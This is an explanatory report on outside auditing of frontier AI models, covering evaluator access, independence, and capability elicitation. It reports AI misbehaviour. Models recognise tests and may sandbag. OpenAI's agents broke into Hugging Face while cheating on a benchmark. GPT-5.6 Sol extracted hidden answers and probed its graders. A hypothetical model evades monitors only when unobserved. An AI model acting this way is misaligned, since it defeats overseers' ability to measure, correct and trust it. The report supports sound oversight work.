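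Around 2017, the algorithm that ranked posts in Facebook users' feeds gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic or low-quality material. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur (2024), who describe the case in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, suggest that an earlier audit of how Facebook built the algorithm might have made the company justify or drop the weighting.

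Records are weak evidence of how a finished model behaves, because the same training data can produce models that differ greatly in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The developer also chooses which records to provide, unless the auditor can search them herself. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described outside access to source code, training data and internal test results as "currently highly limited".

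### The case for black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur argue that an auditor who has only the data, the training procedure or the model's design can spot obvious flaws but can't tell how the released model will behave. For that, she needs access to the trained model itself. Querying the model is the least intrusive form of access, so they conclude that every auditor should have at least this black-box access.

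They also see advantages in black-box access besides its being the least a developer can offer. Queries reveal little about trade secrets or private data. Auditors can run them before release, using situations that haven't arisen yet. The same test works on systems with different designs, so auditors can standardise it and repeat it cheaply. Black-box testing also suits software better than people. A manager who knows she is being watched can pretend to favour different applicants, whereas they believe a black-box audit of an AI system is guaranteed to reflect how it behaves in practice.

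That guarantee fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if the developer has trained it on the test questions. Cen and Alur do acknowledge other limits. An auditor can't learn from queries what the developers intended, which can affect legal responsibility, or whether they followed good practice.

One proposal for deciding what further access an auditor needs is to treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The parties first agree on a presumption, for example that a hiring tool treats men and women equally, and on who has to disprove it. They then agree on acceptable rates of failing a fair tool and passing an unfair one. The auditor can use those choices to calculate how much evidence she needs, and ask for deeper access if queries alone can't provide it.

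Cen and Alur's position is partly compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, because black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient. They disagree about how often auditors need more. Cen and Alur think full access to everything that went into a model is often unnecessary. Their main example is a New York City law on hiring software, which requires auditors to compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. An auditor can estimate these averages well by submitting enough applications. The claim about pathogens, however, concerns the worst answer a determined person could extract, which no practical number of random queries can determine.

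While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google made the stronger claim that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and the unlearning results are good evidence against relying on inputs and outputs alone to test for dangerous knowledge.

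### Access Levels and the EU's code of practice

The terms black-box and white-box describe access to the model, but an evaluator also needs information and time. Charnock and colleagues treat these as three separate dimensions and combine them into three Access Levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries before release, including a helpful-only version, visible reasoning and removable filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, the filters themselves |
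| Information | Topics in the training data, the standing instructions, statements about internal tests, a description of the safeguards | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | A breakdown of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

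One dimension of access can partly make up for another. An evaluator with little time benefits more from token probabilities than from a thousand pages of documents. But the dimensions are not interchangeable, since a backdoor may be almost impossible to find through queries, even for someone who has the entire training dataset.

The levels are meant to clarify the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The code requires developers to give evaluators "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients, the raw scores behind token probabilities, the model's reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures. Outside evaluators must also receive adequate information, time and other resources.

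The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practices, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Best practice is what developers of such models accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. The state of the art is the forefront of research and technology that goes beyond best practice. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods.

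The code's wording only partly supports that match. It lists activations and gradients alongside visible reasoning, with the same qualification, and does not reserve them for unusually innovative audits. According to a recital reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That would make AL2 the usual minimum, rather than the AL1 that Charnock and colleagues propose. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

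If best practice depends on what developers accept, developers that all offer outsiders little access can argue that this is best practice. Charnock and colleagues worked from what companies had publicly disclosed, so their levels partly describe current practice. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers, and some developers have already provided parts of it. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of their filters and details of how the filters worked, which helped the two bodies find weaknesses.

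### How long evaluators get

Evaluators often have to work quickly. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Elsewhere in the paper they give the time as one week, the same as for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.

The code of practice gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, though people sometimes mistakenly describe it as a fixed requirement. A week is five business days, a quarter of that time. Charnock and colleagues noted some improvement in 2025, but in January 2026 they still knew of no leading developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

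In one to three weeks, an evaluator can run existing tests and try familiar attacks, which will often find only obvious problems. She usually can't design a new test, build software that helps the model use tools well, or rerun a test that broke. If the model performs poorly, the result may reflect her hurried work more than the model's limits. With more time, she can also catch tests that exaggerate what the model can do.

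A long evaluation requires the developer to assign staff to help and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so the evaluator spends four weeks testing a different version from the one customers receive. Embedded evaluators could follow those changes as they happen.

A short deadline also makes information less useful, because auditors don't have time to read it. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could read that statement in almost no time, but could not verify it without seeing the results.

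### Keeping secrets while letting auditors in

Developers worry that deeper access will lead to leaks. Information can leak even if an evaluator never gets a copy of the weights. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a closed model's internal design, and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator could also misuse a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how between them.

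A research interface is the most direct technical remedy. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the auditor submits analyses from her own computer. Deciding which analyses are safe is difficult, and a ban on sharing weights doesn't work. Casper and colleagues explain that a small sample of weights might reveal little, while some calculations that combine weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the weights. They suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer rejects a request. Another option is to have the auditor develop her tests on a mock model, then run the finished tests on the real one. Nobody has yet designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

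Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of computer hardware, can hide the model from the auditor and her test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train on them. For now, all parties have to be online at the same time, and these privacy tools need to become more efficient before they can reliably handle large-scale evaluations. To keep tests secret, the code of practice instead forbids developers from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's queries and results without her express permission.

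Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, with full white-box access but no outside connection. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them from about 80 countries. The auditors would have to travel, and the developer would have to provide the room and staff to supervise them. Auditors could still disclose what they remembered after leaving.

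Contracts can help protect sensitive information in ways a locked room can't. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses, receive training in handling such information, and face penalties if they misuse it. AI developers can add controls such as accounts that expire, access limited to what each person needs, and logs of every file opened. Penalties can't reverse a leak, though, and they won't deter someone who expects to escape detection. It is also unclear whether, without new laws, companies could enforce confidentiality on outside auditors as effectively as on their own employees.

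Both papers argue that these measures can keep the risk acceptable. Casper and colleagues note that employees, whom rival companies regularly recruit, may pose a greater threat of passing on know-how than auditors do. The comparison is sensible, but it rests mainly on experience in other industries, and white-box audits of leading closed models have no track record to check it against. The case is strongest for AL2, which requires no copy of the weights and uses forms of access that companies have sometimes already offered.

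### What open weights leave closed

Publishing a model's weights gives every capable outsider the same model access as AL3. Auditors face no deadline after release, and they can't leak weights that are already public. Che and colleagues could retrain and attack 65 versions of Llama without negotiating for interfaces or secure rooms.

Access to information doesn't improve in the same way. An open-weight developer may publish less about its training data and internal tests than AL1 requires. Suppose it says that it filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. An auditor can show that the model answers biology questions badly, but the cause might be the filtering or later training that hid the knowledge. Fine-tuning helps to distinguish the two, since hidden knowledge tends to return quickly. The auditor would still need the developer's records to check whether and how thoroughly it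 filtered the data, and whether it ran tests with worrying results that it never published.

Having access also doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. Meta had full access to Llama 2 and Llama 3 before releasing them, but Che and colleagues note that its published red-teaming reports did not mention any tampering attacks. Outsiders could run such attacks only once the weights were public. To test an open-weight model before release, an auditor has to ask the developer for access, as with a closed one.

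## Who appoints and pays the auditor, and who controls publication

An auditor with deep access may discover that a chatbot helps novices with pathogens. Her contract largely determines whether anyone outside the company hears about it. If the developer chose her, pays her, can end her access and must approve her report, it has several chances to soften the finding or keep it private.

### How auditors lose their independence

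An auditor who relies on one developer for much of her income has a reason to keep it happy. Without lying, she can decide that an odd result doesn't deserve another week's work, or call a weakness "moderate" when someone with nothing at stake would call it serious. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) examine private companies that evaluate language models, such as Scale AI, and argue that bias is common even among evaluators who act in good faith.

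An auditor's other business with a developer can matter more than the audit fee. If a consultancy earns far more from a joint venture with the developer than from auditing it, a harsh report puts the larger sum at risk. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that anyone who assesses an AI company from the inside should have no other significant business with it.

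A developer can also get a lenient audit without pressuring anyone, by hiring the auditor whose methods worry it least. This is the danger behind Scholl's comparison with credit rating agencies.

An evaluator that refuses fees still needs the company's cooperation. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that disliked a report could withdraw the access and tokens.

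Government institutes that work under voluntary agreements have the same weakness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, which is publicly funded and does not depend on OpenAI's fees, found a single attack pattern that got round GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then said it had fixed the problem. The institute had no right to retest the model, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that it could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed.

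Control over publication can undo all the other protections. METR evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. In a note on independence, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. The disclosure is useful, but readers still can't tell whether the text changed before OpenAI approved it.

Some conflicts of interest have little to do with money. The field is small, and people move between AI companies and the organisations that assess them. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before launching an auditing institute called AVERI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Auditors with this kind of experience know where to look, but they can also end up judging former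 colleagues. OpenAI's rules for outside assessors, published in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026, cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

### Testing the finished model or watching it develop

Before autumn 2026, outside evaluators usually got access to a model late, with a few days or weeks to test a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one point in training). According to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research received one checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. The model was released in February. Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

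A late checkpoint gives little evidence of how the model came to behave as it does. Suppose training rewarded a model for evading its monitors, and later training taught it to stop only when it suspects a test. An auditor with only the final checkpoint might see nothing wrong, while one who also had the training records and earlier checkpoints could see the evasion appear and then seem to vanish.

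Harm can also happen before there is a finished model to test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark that OpenAI was running internally. Testing OpenAI's next model before its release would have been too late to prevent the attack.

Apollo's assignment at OpenAI reaches back into development for this reason. It will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces from OpenAI's post. "Subversion" here means covertly working against the developer's intentions:

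- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

An outsider could test the claim about red-teaming using the finished model. She needs the company's records to test the claims about training and internal use, and its monitoring systems to test the claim about detection.

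Early access also has drawbacks. Assessors see more trade secrets, so the company has more reason to restrict what they publish. Assessors may spend months working alongside the developers and come to share their assumptions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment. In the negotiations that followed, both companies feared leaks of trade secrets and sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become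 more open.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. The agreements with METR at Anthropic and with Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI have the most detailed public terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each person |
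| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training checkpoints and data; test results; monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything beyond the agreed list, unless OpenAI grants a request |
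| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; with others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first | Approved researchers |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

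METR has the most freedom of the three. Anthropic fixed the categories for redaction in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds details of model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. METR's team also works separately from its colleagues, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

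Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators at the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR's tier adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

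Accenture's role is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's stated principles. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and attack Anthropic's models and check whether they behave as intended. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture might be large enough to lose Anthropic's business without much harm, which could satisfy a rule about dependence. It would still fail the test in the evaluators' open letter, which covers other significant business of any kind.

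OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI's general description of the access it offers is broader. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, but only "based on what each evaluation needs".

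Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees point out what assessors have overlooked, she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

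Apollo may publish something an employee said in those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing a misunderstanding from a casual chat, but it works badly for facts that people rarely write down, such as a manager pressing staff to stop looking into a problem.

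METR's work at OpenAI consists of an assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and a planned test of its monitoring. Within that run, METR will choose its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

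Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but an outsider should still treat it as a second party's help with development unless Goodfire also publishes conclusions that OpenAI cannot control.

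The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models weakens OpenAI's programme as public evidence more than any other rule, because examining such models is one of the main reasons for an auditor to be inside the company. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. Somebody besides the executives will therefore see the findings, but the public will have to rely on a committee that belongs to OpenAI's wider organisation.

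### What redaction did to one report

On November 5, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR worked with internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI itself. The study was separate from the embedded programme, but it shows how redactions work in practice.

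Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

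His argument is plausible, but a company could make it about almost any detailed evidence of rapid progress. The report also isn't a clear test of whether METR can publish findings Anthropic dislikes, because it appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may please investors as well as alarm regulators. A report that Anthropic had ignored its own safety rules would be a better test.

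### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, while it was negotiating with its future assessors. A spokesperson said the employees had violated "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

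Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that the company would cut corners on safety in private as a result. OpenAI disputed the two men's description. It said that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its work and that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

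Both accounts could be partly true, because someone might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the messages and the policy. Fair or not, the dismissals may make other employees say less to evaluators, even in interviews that the company has approved.

On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. This would address part of the problem. Private interviews help only if employees trust that the company won't punish them for taking part, so an agreement would also need a promise not to retaliate.

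### Standards for evaluators and other ways to pay them

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, and will also report what access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then discount a reassuring finding if the assessor never saw the relevant data.

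Publishing a list of a developer's refusals does not give the assessor the data it was refused, and the developer has little reason to fear the list unless customers, investors or regulators act on it. Companies have also set their own conditions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed seven principles for assessors in September, including giving the company time to fix problems before they publish. Delaying publication is sensible when a finding would help attackers, provided the delay has a fixed end.

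An auditor funded by donations can avoid charging the developer a fee but still rely on it for other support. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Nonprofits in talks with Anthropic would likewise use their own money. This arrangement suits a pilot, but auditing every leading developer each year would cost far more. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. Donors may also have views about AI that affect which questions they will fund.

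Governments could pay for audits instead, and to some extent already do. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack on the AI itself to build an exploit that worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this work, which was done under a voluntary agreement. Government staff can have national security expertise that private evaluators lack, but a ministry that wants its country to win an AI race may not welcome bad news about the country's leading AI company.

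A levy on all large developers could make the industry pay for audits without letting developers choose their auditors. A separate body would collect the money and assign the auditors, so a developer could not reward a lenient auditor with another contract. This would require the legal power to collect the levy and to make developers admit the auditors assigned to them. The body would also need protection from influence by the industry that funds it.

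### Small teams and voluntary terms

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Big banks get teams of resident examiners who follow processes refined over decades. Six researchers with an employee's access would also have an employee's volume of documents to read, and they would have to design their own tests.

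The investigation of the Hugging Face incident supports his concern. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

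Apollo's team will have up to 24 person-months, far more than that investigation's maximum of 18 person-days on site. Six people could thoroughly check a few well-chosen claims, but their work could not support a verdict on the whole company, and the companies should not present it as one. Krell himself would rather have METR inside Anthropic than not, and thinks the real test is whether the company adds evaluators as its models grow more capable.

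The arrangements are also voluntary, so a company could decline to renew an agreement after a damaging report. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* offers a hopeful precedent in Euro NCAP, which has published crash test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part actively and voluntarily because they value a strong rating. This suggests that reputation can sustain a voluntary scheme once buyers consider its results.

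AI companies have a weaker incentive of this kind. Euro NCAP gives every car a rating that buyers can compare, whereas each AI company has negotiated different terms with different assessors. A crash tester can also obtain a car without the manufacturer's permission, while nobody outside OpenAI can obtain its internal models. NPR found that without uniform rules, evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess. A voluntary scheme is better than none, and pilots may show what a later rule should require, but its main weakness is that the company with the most to hide can choose not to join.

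### Commissioning an audit of an open model

Once an open-weight model's weights are public, anyone can pay an auditor to test it, including a government institute, a hospital that wants to use the model, an insurer or a charity. The developer can't choose the auditor, approve her staff or redact her report. However, the auditor still needs the developer's cooperation to see its records or interview its employees.

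Finding someone to pay is harder because everyone who uses the model benefits from an audit, but each can wait for somebody else to commission it. A hospital will pay to learn whether the model handles its patient records safely, but has much less reason to investigate whether strangers could use it to make weapons. Public money is the most natural way to fund that second kind of investigation.

The sponsor may also want the model to do badly. A company that sells a closed model could commission an audit of a free competitor and publish only the damaging findings. The protections are the same as when a developer pays: a scope and criteria that the auditor sets beforehand, her right to publish whatever she finds, and disclosure of who paid.

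An audit is more useful if its sponsor can act on the findings. A hospital can decide not to install the model, and a government can warn others or stop its own agencies from using it. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own open models. An outsider who hopes to stop a release therefore needs access beforehand, through either the developer's invitation or a law.

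## Measuring dangerous capabilities without understating them

Once the auditor has a contract and access, testers can run a capability evaluation, in which they give the model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. A model that breaks into a test server has that ability, but if it fails, the testers have learned only that it failed with their prompts, their tools and the computing time they paid for. A more persistent tester might get it to succeed.

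Charnock and colleagues use the term "false negative" for a dangerous capability that evaluators fail to detect. Evaluators can also report a danger that isn't there, which might keep a useful biology assistant from researchers. Before a release, missing a real danger is usually the more harmful mistake, so evaluators try to get the strongest performance they can from a model.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

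A score of 62 out of 100 means little unless readers know how hard the tasks were. METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the same tasks as the AI agents, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

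METR then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

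Human baselines take a lot of work, and many are missing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) timed experts on over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the others. Capability estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) reports that when it moved to a new task suite and new testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

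### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance a model can give. METR starts by connecting the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its work step by step. Staff try different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, so that they don't tune their setup to the test. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, which is longer than some outside evaluators get before a release.

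Testers use a helpful-only version of the model if they can get one, so that they don't mistake refusals for inability. Reading the model's reasoning helps them distinguish a weak attempt from a real limit. A model may also underperform on purpose, which is harder to detect. Fine-tuning can recover knowledge that no prompt elicited, as it did in the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues.

Testers also have to decide how much computing to pay for. An agent uses tokens whenever it reasons, runs a command or reads a result, and most evaluations cap the total. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a low cap can lead testers to underestimate a model. One recent model had a time horizon on cyber tasks, this time at an 80% success rate, of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million.

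Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. Newer models also gain more from large token budgets than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a low cap can understate how fast models are improving as well as what they can do.

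McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They raised the token budgets, had the models summarise earlier work when their memory filled up, and let them submit up to 999 answers. The gains below start from the top of each benchmark's usual budget range:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
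|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

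The two large averages have margins of error of 10 to 11 points, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already use large token budgets for them. AISI found that software scores were about 25% higher with ten million tokens than with one million.

This method can also overstate what a model would do for a user. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct. In runs where the model received no feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when they counted only the first or last answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. Counting any correct answer is realistic for hacking, because a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked. It is less realistic for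 a novice growing cells, who may wait days for a result and still not know what went wrong.

### What a failed test leaves open

Anthropic's Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the result was weak evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer checkpoint of the model later completed both of AISI's simulated attacks. That checkpoint may have succeeded because it was more capable, not because of better elicitation. Either way, an audit that treated the earlier failure as a limit would soon have been out of date.

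Testers can at least check whether a model was still improving when they stopped. If y(B) is the score at the largest budget B, McFadyen and colleagues calculate:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The metric g is the recent rate of improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% with five million tokens and 63% with ten million, g is about 10. The remaining growth counts as weak when g is below 1. All six models on TerminalBench and all ten on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were still above that threshold at the largest budget, so their scores are lower bounds. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but a poor scaffold can also flatten it.

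Raising the token budget until scores level off may cost too much. On its cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. If a doubling adds four points, gaining another twenty requires 32 times as many tokens. A more practical limit is what the attacker in the threat model could afford. The auditor can spend that much and state the amount in her report. She should add a margin because token prices keep falling.

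### How scoring changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR ran its time horizon tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests used to grade it.

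METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When a model cheats, scoring the run as a success or a failure requires an assumption about whether the model could have done the task honestly. Discarding the runs avoided this assumption but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed, which is why the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. That interval reflects the variation in the data under one scoring rule and doesn't cover the choice of rule, which changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

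METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. For that it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own evidence. (METR says that OpenAI's review of the post did not change its conclusions or tone.)

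In an audit of dangerous capabilities, a model that breaks into its own grading system has shown some hacking skill, even if it never did the assigned task. Counting the run only as a failure would miss this. An auditor should decide in advance how to score runs in which the model cheats, also publish the result under the alternative scoring rules, and report the cheating as a separate finding.

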